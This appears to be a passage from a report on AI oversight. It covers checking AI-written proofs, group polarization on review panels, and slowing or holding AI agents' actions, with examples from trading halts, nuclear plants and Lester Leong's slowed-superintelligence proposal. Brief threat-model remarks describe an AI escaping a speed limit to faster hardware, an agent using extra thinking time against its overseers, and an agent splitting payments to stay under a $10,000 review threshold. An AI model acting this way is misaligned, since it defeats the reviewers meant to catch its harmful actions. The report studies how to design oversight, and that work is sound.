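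A checker will never accept a proof of that false statement, but it will accept a proof of a true statement that nobody meant to ask about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of 290 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have assumed so.

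Checking the statement can also take a lot of work. An AI system has now written a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. At 1,000 lines an hour, someone could read them in a day, but Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. Extra time would help an overseer a lot here, because the task is finite and an expert knows what to look for.

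A person can know that a proof is correct without understanding it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) presents a 265-page draft guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems. The draft relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Rubinstein also checked a shortened Lean version of the proof, which appeared five days after the original and has 76,000 lines. A person could read it in 76 hours at 1,000 lines an hour. Shortening the proof has done more to bring it within human reach than any plausible increase in reading speed, because a person would have had to read the original more than 200 times faster to get the same benefit.

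The Riemann hypothesis example therefore counts against the premise that overseers must understand the results an AI depends on. People could rely on this proof before anyone had followed it from beginning to end, because they understood the statement and had good reason to trust the checkers.

### Work that no program can check

No program can check most of the work people want from AI the way Lean checks a proof. Suppose a health ministry asks an AI whether to replace a cancer screening programme with a new blood test. Officials can check the arithmetic and look up the studies it cites, but nobody can define a good screening policy in two lines, and no program can confirm that the AI has left out nothing important. If the test works less well in people with a common illness that the plan never mentions, the officials will notice only if they know enough to ask about that illness.

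GPQA shows how hard this kind of checking can be. The non-experts just had to pick the correct answer from four options, but after half an hour they were right only about a third of the time. Every way they had of testing an answer depended on their own understanding of the subject.

A research plan is similar. A supervisor can verify that the budget adds up, but has to judge whether the central idea is promising, and the results may take five years to arrive. An extra month would help, because the supervisor could learn more of the background and consult specialists. More time stops helping when the supervisor can no longer tell a good explanation from a bad one, and the supervisor may not realise when this happens.

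Overseers can sometimes make part of such a problem easier to check. The ministry could ask the AI to predict the results of a small trial and wait to see whether the predictions come true, or split the question into simpler ones.

Even a formal proof covers only the properties people think to specify. A bank could prove that its payment software never pays out more than a customer's balance, but the software could still send every payment to the wrong person.

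## Does longer group discussion improve judgement or make it more extreme?

Organisations usually leave their most important decisions to groups. For example, a company is more likely to have a committee than a single engineer decide whether to release a new AI model, partly because a group may think of a danger that any one member would miss. But if six reviewers spend an hour discussing one case, they use time in which each of them could have reviewed a separate case alone.

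When most members of a group lean the same way at the start, discussion also tends to push them further in that direction. Psychologists call this group polarization. The name is confusing because the members usually end up agreeing more than they did before, rather than splitting into two hostile camps as people in a polarized country do.

### From risky shifts to group polarization

The research began with an MIT master's thesis, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (Stoner, 1961). Stoner asked male graduate students of industrial management how much risk an imaginary person should take, for example by choosing a company that might not stay financially sound. The students answered alone, then discussed the questions in groups and agreed on an answer. *Deliberative Trouble?* (Sunstein, 2000) reports that 12 of the 13 groups generally accepted more risk than their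 members had before the discussion. The students' private opinions also became riskier.

Psychologists named this the "risky shift", but discussing some questions reliably made groups more cautious, such as whether to get married or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. The direction of the shift depended on which way the members already leaned, and the shift was largest on questions where they leaned furthest.

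In 1969 Moscovici and Zavalloni found the same effect in opinions that had nothing to do with risk. French students who liked President de Gaulle and disliked Americans felt more strongly about both after discussing them. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) reports that more than 200 studies had found that discussion makes like-minded people more extreme.

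In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 citizens of Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups. Everyone in a group came from the same city, either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative, so the participants from the two cities ended up further apart. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

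A later article, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), reports that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more uniform, so the participants were not just trying to impress their neighbours. The sample was small, though. Questions like these also have no answer key, so we can't tell whether anyone's judgement got worse.

In a much larger experiment, 3,000 people in 500 mock juries decided how much money a company should pay as punishment for wrongdoing. According to Sunstein, when a jury awarded anything, discussion generally raised the amount above what its median member had wanted. Juries often awarded as much as their harshest member had proposed beforehand, or more. Follow-up work suggested that people who wanted a higher award had the easier case to make, because "we need to send a powerful signal" is hard to argue against.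 "We can't take the risk" might be just as hard to argue against on a safety panel, as might "our competitors will release theirs first" on a product team.

### Why groups move

Discussion may make a group more extreme because its members hear new arguments, most of which favour the side they already lean towards. Suppose three people must decide whether to let an AI agent order a hospital's drugs. Between them they know six arguments in favour and three against, split evenly so that each person starts with two in favour and one against, a balance of +1. Once they have shared everything, each knows all nine arguments and has a balance of +3. All three now favour the proposal more strongly, although nobody was biased or gave in to pressure.

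If each argument for the plan doubles the odds that it is a good one, and each argument against halves them, a balance of +1 means odds of 2 to 1 and a balance of +3 means odds of 8 to 1. The panel is right to be more confident if the nine arguments are independent and fairly represent the evidence. But suppose all three members helped to build the agent, and there are nine more arguments against the plan that none of them knows. The true balance is 6 − 12, or −6, so the discussion has moved them further from the truth, from +1 to +3. Another hour of discussion wouldn't help, because none of them can supply the missing arguments.

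The example assumes that people add up arguments. If they judged by the proportion of favourable arguments instead, the discussion would not change their views, since that proportion is two thirds both before and after it. *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts* (1984) describes an experiment in which the number of arguments and their persuasiveness both affected how far people's views moved, which supports the assumption that people add up arguments.

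It also assumes that people share everything they know, but Brauer and colleagues note that people are more likely to mention arguments that support their existing view. If each panel member mentioned only the arguments in favour, everyone would finish with six for and one against, a balance of +5. The panel would be more confident than its evidence justified. A chair could prevent this by asking each member for their best argument against the plan.

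The other main explanation is social comparison. People want to hold the view their group admires, and hold it a little more strongly than average. Someone who considers himself bold may discover in a meeting that everyone else is just as bold, and become bolder to stay ahead. When several people do this, the group's average view shifts. On an oversight panel, the direction of the shift would depend on whether colleagues admire caution or speed.

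Experiments support both explanations. People shift when they see other members' positions without hearing any reasons, though Sunstein reports that this shift is about half as large as the one discussion produces. He adds that another person's opinion is itself evidence, so reputation may not explain all of this shift. People also shift when they read arguments without learning what anyone else thinks.

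*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes a cleverer test. In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, the researchers formed groups from two opposed camps. If social comparison were the main cause of polarization, each camp should have moved towards its own extreme, widening the gap between them. If arguments were the main cause, each camp should have heard many new arguments from the other, narrowing the gap. The gap shrank a great deal, and although the usual polarization also appeared, it was small by comparison.

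Some researchers took results like these to mean that arguments alone could explain polarization. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends that view against Sanders and Baron, who had argued in 1977 that social comparison mattered too. Isenberg concluded in a 1986 meta-analysis that both contribute and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* presents these as the two explanations that have lasted.

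The two explanations have different implications for how long opinions keep shifting during discussion. If new arguments cause the shift, it should stop once the hospital panel has shared all nine arguments. Social comparison could keep shifting opinions after that, because a member who wants to be slightly ahead of the average must move again whenever the average moves.

### Hardly anyone has varied the length

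Most of these experiments compare opinions before and after a discussion. This measures the effect of discussion, but not whether an hour does more good or harm than ten minutes. To test that, researchers would have to assign some groups to talk for longer than others, and few experiments do this.

Sunstein predicted that a group that met every month would shift a little each time, until its members held views more extreme than any of them had started with. In 2000 he knew of no study that had tested this. He also found no good explanation of when groups stop polarizing, and guessed that they need an outside shock to stop, such as a new member or new facts.

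We also can't easily work out the answer by comparing experiments that used different time limits. In *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues discuss a century of research on whether groups outperform people working alone. Some researchers found that groups did better because members shared good solutions or corrected one another's errors, while others found that groups did worse because members slacked off or quarrelled. The experiments also differed in their tasks, incentives, group sizes and time limits, so nobody can tell which of these differences affected the results.

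The experiment by Brauer and colleagues comes closest to varying the amount of discussion. They formed 35 groups of four students who broadly agreed on five political issues, such as public health insurance and military spending. The students met in pairs for 15 one-minute exchanges, in which each spoke for 30 seconds while the other listened. A schedule determined who spoke about what, so a student might state a view on one issue six times and never mention another.

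Afterwards the students rated every issue, and the researchers measured how far each rating was from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 14. Adjusted for the students' first ratings, the average distance was 5.81 for issues they had discussed and 4.84 for issues they hadn't. The table shows what each part of the discussion added.

| Change in the discussion | Added extremity |
|---|---|
| Stating one's own view once more | 0.09 points |
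| Hearing another statement on the issue | 0.05 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Hearing from one more person | 0.21 points (borderline) |

A student who stated a view six times therefore ended up about half a point more extreme than one who never stated it. Students spoke an average of 2.6 times per issue, so their own statements account for roughly a quarter of the gap between discussed and undiscussed issues. Neither of the classic explanations would predict this part of the shift, because it didn't depend on learning anything from anyone else.

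In a second experiment, Brauer and colleagues told members of some groups to use one another's arguments and members of other groups to avoid doing so. Repetition increased polarization more in the groups whose members borrowed arguments. Hearing a colleague repeat your argument can feel like confirmation, even though the colleague got it from you.

These results suggest that a discussion can keep making people more extreme after it stops producing new arguments. But every session had the same number of exchanges, and the students couldn't ask questions or reply. Brauer and colleagues varied repetition, which is only one thing that happens when a meeting runs long. They also measured how extreme the students' views were, not how accurate they were.

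Part of the effect occurs even without a group. Brauer and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Abraham Tesser, who found that people's evaluations become more extreme just from thinking about something for longer. An overseer who spends an extra hour alone with a suspicious log may become more certain without finding any new evidence.

### Averaging and biased assimilation

Researchers can use mathematical models to simulate a discussion for any number of rounds, but the outcome depends on how people in the model respond to opinions they don't share. In a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and those of the people they talk to. Dandekar, Goel and Lee prove in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012) that under this rule, disagreement between people who talk to each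 other never grows, even if they talk mostly to their own side.

Averaging can push a group further the way it already leans if the members with the most extreme views carry the most weight. But it can't take the group beyond its most extreme member's view, because an average never lies outside the range of opinions that go into it. So averaging can't explain why some mock juries awarded more than their harshest member had proposed.

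Dandekar and colleagues add biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's view and criticize evidence that doesn't. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave people on opposite sides of an issue the same mixed evidence, and both sides' views became more extreme.

Let x be a person's support for some action, from 0 to 1, and let m be the average support among the people they talk to. If people give no separate weight to their own previous opinion, the rule is:

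new support = xᵇm / (xᵇm + (1 − x)ᵇ(1 − m))

The exponent b measures the strength of the bias. When b is 0, the new opinion is m, so the rule becomes simple averaging. When b is 1, someone at 60 per cent support gives a weight of 0.6 to whatever favours the action and 0.4 to whatever opposes it.

Suppose two equal camps are deciding whether to shut down an AI agent. One camp starts at 60 per cent support and the other at 40, and everyone has three quarters of their conversations within their own camp. For someone in the first camp, m is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40, or 55 per cent. If b is 1, their new opinion is 0.6 × 0.55 divided by (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45), which is 65 per cent.

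| Round | Averaging (b = 0) | Biased assimilation (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% |
| 1 | 55% and 45% | 65% and 35% |
| 3 | 51% and 49% | 79% and 21% |
| 5 | 50% and 50% | 94% and 6% |

The two discussions have the same starting opinions and pattern of conversations, and no new facts come up in either, but more rounds bring the camps together in one and drive them apart in the other. If b were 1, a panel whose members all started at 60 per cent would move even faster, reaching 96 per cent after three rounds.

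Milder bias can lead to either outcome, depending on how much the camps mix. Let h be the ratio of a person's contacts in their own camp to their contacts in the other. Dandekar and colleagues prove that the camps reach agreement when b is below 2/(h + 1). In the example h is 3, so the threshold is 0.5, and with b at 0.6 the camps settle at about 88 and 12 per cent. If people had nearly as many contacts in the other camp as in their own, the threshold would rise almost to 1, and people with a bias of 0.6 would end up agreeing. People with a bias of 1 or more would still end up divided.

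In real discussions people may also choose whom to talk to. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of such models, describes one in which people make and break contacts. They split into two almost isolated camps if opinions converge slowly and contact with dissimilar people is rare. Something similar could happen on a panel whose members talk mostly in private chats between meetings.

We can't use the models to work out how long a real panel should talk, because nobody knows the value of b for its members. A panel can also agree and still be wrong. If two camps average their estimates and settle on 50 per cent, one of them may have been right at the start.

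### When discussion brings people together

The political scientist James Fishkin has spent decades running "deliberative polls", in which a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, discusses the issues under favourable conditions, and answers again. One of these polls, America in One Room, brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019 to test whether such discussion reduces polarization.

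*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the discussions were organised. An advisory committee with opposing views checked the briefing materials, which gave the best evidence for and against 47 policy proposals. Organisers assigned people at random to groups of about 13, each with a moderator. Every group discussed five policy areas for 90 minutes each. For each area, experts who disagreed with one another also answered the groups' questions in a 90-minute session. The groups didn't have to reach a verdict, and participants recorded their final opinions in confidence. A control group of 844 people answered the questionnaires without taking part.

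Democrats and Republicans had started at opposite extremes on 26 of the proposals. The parties' average positions moved significantly closer together on 20 of these, according to *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024). The control group hardly changed. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 per cent (Colorado Politics, 2026). Many Republicans had worried that these immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes, but during the weekend they saw evidence that immigrants pay substantial taxes and have low crime rates.

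On average, participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left in the other four areas, rather than all moving to the middle. This suggests that they were responding to what they heard about each issue, though it doesn't prove that their new opinions were better.

America in One Room differed from the Colorado experiment in almost every way that might matter, with mixed groups, balanced materials, moderators, experts and no group verdict. We can't attribute its results to the length of the discussion, because everyone who attended had about three hours on each policy area and the control group had none. Fishkin and colleagues say that in earlier polls, giving people the information without the discussion changed their opinions little or not at all, which suggests that reading time alone isn't enough.

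Ten months later, participants' policy opinions had also moved much of the way back, and there was no clear lasting effect compared with the control group. This matters more for a panel that votes months after deliberating than for one that decides at the end of its meeting.

The result from one weekend could be a fluke, but polarization seems to be uncommon in deliberative polls generally. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues say that such a discussion should move people towards the opinions they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. They examined 21 polls for three ways this might go wrong: opinions becoming more alike, groups moving towards the nearer extreme, and everyone moving towards the views of the socially advantaged. They found that none of these happened strongly or routinely.

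Questions with known answers allow a direct test of accuracy. In 2018 Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment in which a live audience of 5,180 people estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five that talked and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's original guesses. Discussion can help a lot on such questions because one member can explain how they worked out an estimate and another can spot any mistakes.

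Software can now do some of a moderator's work. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind tested the "Habermas Machine", a language model that reads the opinions of people who disagree, drafts a statement they might all accept, and revises it after they criticise it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their opinions often moved closer together. This could save a panel hours of drafting. But a mediator chooses which arguments to pass on. If a panel used an AI mediator to help oversee a similar AI, it would depend on the judgement it was supposed to check.

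### Who should sit on an oversight panel

There is little evidence on how the length of a discussion affects a group's judgement, but fairly strong evidence that its membership does, which suggests choosing a panel's members before deciding how long they should talk. If a company fills a release panel with people who built the model, the panel will probably reach a more favourable verdict than its members would have reached separately. A panel made up entirely of the model's critics will probably reach a harsher one.

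Adding a single sceptic isn't enough. In the mock-jury experiment, the shift depended on the starting median opinion, not on how widely opinions were spread, and a panel with five supporters and one opponent still leans heavily one way. The opponent may also give in, as people did in the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on matching lines by length. Sunstein reports that people made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time under ordinary conditions, but 36.8 per cent when everyone else in the room, all secretly working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer. When one other person answered correctly, errors fell by three quarters, so two sceptics should be much more than twice as useful as one.

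An even split between opposing views is probably the safest mix for a group, especially on unfamiliar problems. Sunstein describes a study in which opposed camps converged most on obscure facts, such as how far below sea level the town of Sodom lay, and least on familiar controversies such as capital punishment, where people had already heard most of the arguments. A question about strange new behaviour in an AI agent is more like the obscure ones. If it turns into a familiar quarrel between a company's safety staff and its product staff, further discussion is less likely to change anyone's mind. Sunstein also finds that people shift their views less when they see themselves as members of rival groups, which is a reason not to have members represent their departments.

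It would be a mistake to invite people to defend a claim that someone can check just to get an even split of opinion. When one member knows the right answer to a factual question, groups usually move towards it, so a panel that must decide whether a piece of code can delete patient records needs someone who can read the code. Members should also bring different evidence. Three people who have read the same AI-written summary start with the same arguments and have little to teach one another, even if their opinions differ.

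Members can write down their opinions and reasons before they meet, so that the panel has everyone's arguments from before anyone heard which way the others lean. A secret vote at the end is useful but can't replace this step, because anonymous opinions in Colorado shifted too. If the panel is much more confident by the end, the chair can compare members' answers from before and after the discussion and ask which new fact or argument made them more confident. If nobody can name one, the panel would do better to adjourn and run another test on the agent than to talk for another hour.

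## Would slowing AI down give overseers enough time?

A panel can adjourn to run another test only if the AI does nothing irreversible in the meantime. Suppose an AI agent pays a large company's bills. The company could run the agent more slowly, so that it pays a bill every few minutes instead of every few seconds. It could instead hold selected payments, such as those to new suppliers, until a person approves them. It could ask the bank to wait a day before completing each payment, so that staff can cancel mistakes. Or the agent's developer could wait longer before replacing it with a more capable model.

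Running an AI more slowly, holding its actions or delaying their effects gives people time to judge particular actions. Developing AI more slowly gives them time to build better tests and learn how a system fails, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has to judge a payment this afternoon.

### Slower agents or fewer reviews

If an agent acts every 6 seconds and a review takes 3 minutes, the agent takes 30 actions during each review. A single reviewer can check every action only if the agent runs 30 times slower. If the agent runs at full speed, the reviewer can check one action in 30.

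| Time between actions | Actions in an eight-hour shift | Actions reviewed | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 4,800 | 160 | 1 in 30 |
| 30 seconds | 960 | 160 | 1 in 6 |
| 3 minutes | 160 | 160 | All |

The reviewer checks 160 actions in every row. Slowing the agent only removes the 4,640 actions that nobody would have checked.

Suppose one payment in 100 is harmful and the reviewer recognises every harmful payment they see. At full speed, there are 48 harmful payments in a shift. If the software that selects payments for review catches 40 of them, the other eight go through, along with about 4,750 good payments. At a thirtieth of the speed, the reviewer sees every payment and no harmful ones go through, but the company makes only about 158 good payments. Holding only selected payments for review is better if the harm is an occasional duplicate payment. Slowing the whole agent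 makes more sense if one bad action could be ruinous, or if nobody knows which actions to select.

It also matters whether the agent thinks more slowly or only acts more slowly. If the company slows only the actions, from one every 6 seconds to one every 3 minutes, an agent that writes 60 tokens a second can write 10,800 tokens per action instead of 360. That 30-fold increase in thinking is good if the agent uses it to catch its own mistakes, but bad if the agent is working against its overseers.

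### Choosing what to hold

Recent guidance mostly favours holding certain actions until a person decides on them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, with fewer approvals for agents that prove reliable. However, an agent's good record is weaker evidence of reliability if the developer has since replaced its underlying model.

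*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds two triggers. An agent can ask for help when it is uncertain, and the software that coordinates several agents can call for a review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. The second trigger is needed because an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask for help.

A reviewer can hold one of an agent's actions without stopping everything else. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes software that traces which planned actions depend on the held one and lets the others continue. If an agent is organising a conference and a manager is still considering the deposit for the venue, the agent can go on drafting the programme but can't send out invitations with the address. A long review then delays much less work, so people are less tempted to skip it. The software has to find every dependency, though, which is harder when agents share files or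 hand work to one another.

Another option is for a workplace to slow its agents only when reviewers are overloaded. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait and how long people spend on them. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system has to add delay, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Pausing an agent must also pause any sub-agents it started, which can otherwise keep running unnoticed.

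The law does not yet reflect these proposals. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's approach suits agents poorly because agents are meant to work largely without people. The EU has also postponed the high-risk obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

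### Letting the action through but delaying its effects

A 2016 cryptocurrency theft shows how useful delayed effects can be. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network. An attacker exploited a flaw in it to move about $50 million into a separate account, but the program's rules blocked withdrawals from that account for about a month. Ethereum's users spent the month arguing about what to do, and most then adopted a change to the network's software that returned the money.

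The month-long delay gave thousands of people time to deliberate after the harmful action had happened. Ethereum's public records also helped, because they let people notice the theft within hours. If nobody had looked at the account, the delay would have been wasted. The remedy also had a drawback, because some users rejected the change and kept the old network going as a rival currency.

Many actions, such as sending someone a confidential file, have no such waiting period, so the review has to come first.

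### Slow substrates

Lester Leong has proposed a much more radical slowdown for AI that is more capable than people. In *Slowed ASI*, from 2024, Leong starts from Nick Bostrom's observation that a superintelligence could surpass people in the quality of its thinking, its speed, or the number of minds working together. Leong combines them in one equation:

total intelligence = quality × speed × number of agents

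If an AI had ten times a person's quality of thought but a hundredth of the speed, multiplying quality by speed would give a tenth of the person's result. Leong imagines a plant that takes 30 or 40 years to produce a theory as good as relativity, which Einstein developed in about ten. The theory would be just as valuable, and people would have decades to watch it develop.

Leong would build the AI on a physical medium that computes slowly, such as DNA, enzymes or oscillating chemical reactions. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that an ordinary computer with a speed limit would be easier to build. Leong agrees that it would do for experiments, but worries that an AI could remove the limit or escape to faster hardware. Even old computers might be too fast, since calculators from the 1960s could multiply faster than any person.

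Leong expects developers to begin training on fast hardware and move the AI to slower hardware afterwards. This leaves a gap in the proposal, because the AI would run fast at first, and anyone who kept a copy could still run it at full speed.

The equation is also doubtful because it assumes that slowing an AI down enough can cancel out any advantage in the quality of its thinking. A person could study a plan for 40 years and still miss what was wrong with it. People who use the chimpanzee argument reject this assumption, and the equation gives them no reason to accept it.

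In 2026 Leong extended the idea by proposing a weaker but much faster AI as the overseer. The stronger AI would act perhaps once a month and send all its output through one channel that the overseer controls. The overseer would approve or veto each bit (a 0 or 1) before it reached the outside world. Leong calculates that checking every possible continuation 60 bits ahead takes about 10¹⁸ operations (2⁶⁰), which a fast enough overseer could manage.

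Sixty bits is only seven or eight letters of ordinary text, however, and a harmful plan could run to many pages. Leong replies that the overseer would judge each piece in light of what came before. If a message had begun to authorise the release of strategic weapons, the overseer could guess the next word and block it. That works when the overseer can recognise the danger, but it wouldn't work for the design of an enzyme that looks useful but turns out to be poisonous when someone makes it.

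Leong's version does account for the difference between thinking time and clock time. An overseer that could do a century of thinking in a second would still need days to manufacture a vaccine or weeks to persuade a government. The stronger AI therefore has to be slow in clock time as well as relative to its overseer.

### The StarCraft test

Leong tested part of the idea with StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather minerals, build bases and fight in real time. Software converted the game's state into text for GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, and turned the model's replies into a queue of moves. Replies took about 6 seconds on average. Leong added delays and ran ten games at each setting against the game's easiest built-in opponent, which follows a fixed script.

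| Added delay | Average time per reply | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 seconds | 10 |
| 100% | 12 seconds | 10 |
| 200% | 18 seconds | 9 |
| 300% | 25 seconds | 7 |
| 400% | 31 seconds | 2 |
| 500% | 37 seconds | 0 |

The game kept running while the model generated its replies. In earlier tests where the game paused for each reply, GPT-3.5 had won about half its games against a much harder opponent. Without those pauses, it won none against that opponent, even before Leong added any delay.

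The results show that delay can outweigh the benefit of better reasoning when the situation keeps changing. The fall from ten wins to none is too large to be due to chance, but with only ten games per setting, the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. Seven wins out of ten, for example, is compatible with a true winning rate of anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent.

Leong says the model kept making good decisions, but too late. In one lost game, it did call for more army buildings while its base was under attack. But almost fourteen minutes in, it also described the game as in its early stage and had more than 12,000 minerals unspent, so its judgement may not have been as good as Leong suggests.

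The test provides little evidence about supervision. The script won by destroying a base before the next reply arrived, without having to understand or review the model's plans, whereas an overseer has to work out whether a plan is safe.

GPT-3.5 is also long outdated. Leong expected that later models, which reason at length before answering, might detect that they were too slow and switch to strategies that need fewer quick reactions. Delay would then protect less well against the systems people most want to slow down.

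Leong has also suggested a better experiment, which would run a stronger model slowly and a weaker one quickly, then test whether the weaker one could supervise a task that it couldn't supervise at equal speeds. If the weaker model's success rate levelled off well short of 100 per cent no matter how much extra time it had, slowing the stronger model further wouldn't help.

### What trading halts have achieved

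Stock exchanges have interrupted fast markets for decades. US exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

The market hit the 7 per cent limit on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. An industry working group later concluded that the halts had calmed trading without doing harm. But they didn't stop prices falling. On 16 March the index hit the limit almost as soon as trading opened and finished the day down 12 per cent. If the news justified that fall, the halt didn't fail, because halts are meant to let people take in information and find buyers.

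Earlier evidence is less encouraging. Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin (1994) compared halts in individual New York stocks with periods when prices moved just as sharply but trading continued. On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230 per cent higher than after the comparison periods, and volatility was 50 to 115 per cent higher. Exchanges may have halted the stocks with the most unsettling news, which would explain some of the difference, but the pause clearly did not calm every trader.

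An announced limit can even bring on the panic it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5 per cent and closing it for the day when it fell 7 per cent. On 7 January the market reached the second limit almost immediately after the first halt ended, and closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days. Investors who expect a closure have a reason to sell while they still can, which economists call the magnet effect. Hui Chen and colleagues have shown in a mathematical model how this makes prices more volatile as they approach the limit. The Chinese market was already falling, so the rule was probably not the only cause.

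A similar problem could arise with AI agents. If a company holds every payment above $10,000, an agent that is rewarded for finishing quickly may learn to split a large bill into several payments of $9,000. Random checks below the limit would make splitting bills less worthwhile.

A pause in trading can help even when it is too short for anyone to deliberate. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major share-index contract for five seconds. The pause interrupted a run of automatic selling and let new buyers' orders arrive. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. People had more time to correct the damage afterwards, when exchanges cancelled thousands of trades in individual shares at absurd prices, some as low as a penny.

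The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. A blink lasts several hundred times as long. This "speed bump" gives the exchange's computer time to update some of its customers' prices before a faster trader can exploit the old ones. Haoming Chen and colleagues found that a different speed bump, on the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha, worsened conditions for traders on other exchanges. It delayed some traders but let others pay to avoid the delay.

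Very short delays can protect people if a program can use the time to check what the AI is about to do. For example, an AI agent could wait a second while software checks that a payment matches an invoice. But if the decision needs human judgement, the delay has to be long enough for a person to read the case.

### Thirty minutes without an operator

Nuclear engineers assume that operators may not think clearly in the first minutes of an accident. Under a common design rule, a plant's automatic systems must be able to handle the accidents the plant is designed for without help from operators for the first 30 minutes. Operators may still act during that time.

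Thirty minutes is a convention, and not every country uses it. German standards have long applied it, while Canadian guidance allows 30 minutes for actions in the control room and an hour for actions elsewhere in the plant. Under an American standard, the minimum time depends on the type of accident and the number of steps the operators must take. The AP1000, a newer American reactor, can cool itself for 72 hours without operators.

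The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why early decisions are risky. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency pumps started automatically, but less than five minutes into the accident the operators cut back their flow because a misleading instrument reading made them think there was too much water. The reactor would have been safer if they had left the pumps alone.

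The operators had settled on the wrong explanation and kept misreading the situation for more than two hours, until a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift suggested closing a backup valve. The newcomer's suggestion helped more than extra time to think.

The rule works without slowing the reactor down because automatic systems can shut down the chain reaction in seconds and then cool the fuel, which keeps producing heat. Engineers know what a safe state looks like and can test whether the plant reaches it. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database might leave doctors unable to read either copy. For a pause to give people half an hour, designers would first have to give the agent a safe stopping point, for example by keeping the old database running until the new one is complete.

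### The price of delay

An agent slowed 30-fold may keep much of its value for work that people would otherwise do by hand. If a clerk takes ten minutes to process a bill and three minutes to check one, a slowed agent with a full-time reviewer gets through more than three times as many bills as the clerk would alone. The advantage disappears if checking takes as long as doing the work.

Leong argues that a superintelligence would lose little by working slowly, because people take years to absorb a major discovery anyway. One new antibiotic or important proof a month would still be extraordinary. This seems right for discoveries that need long study, but patients who need the antibiotic would want it a month sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also makes this point about delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that his father died of a disease that became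 curable a few years later. Amodei still wants AI development to slow down.

In an emergency, a delay can do more harm than a hasty mistake. If an AI agent defending a company's network has to wait three minutes for approval of each action, an intruder could copy the files before the first approval arrives. The company could authorise a few reversible actions in advance, such as disconnecting a computer, and have people review them afterwards. Actions that are hard to undo, such as wiping the computer, would still need approval first.

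People also need a way to stop an agent quickly, and to know what they are stopping. In August 2012, a faulty update caused software at the trading firm Knight Capital to send millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new software from the servers where it was working properly. A control that halted all trading at once would have given them time to find the fault.

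Knight Capital was also warned before trading opened that morning, when an automated system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Extra review time often goes unused in the same way. Reid and colleagues describe a way to test whether a delay is worth having. Reviewers judge past cases with ample time, and the company compares the results with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. If the two are much the same, the company should look for something other than a longer deadline.

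### Companies that slow down and companies that don't

A developer that slows its own AI may lose customers to one that doesn't. Leong responds that companies race because nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe at any speed, so a proven safe method would make them more willing to slow down. One reader replied that AI companies mostly believe they can find safe methods that are faster than Leong's. If so, they would see Leong's method as an unnecessary handicap.

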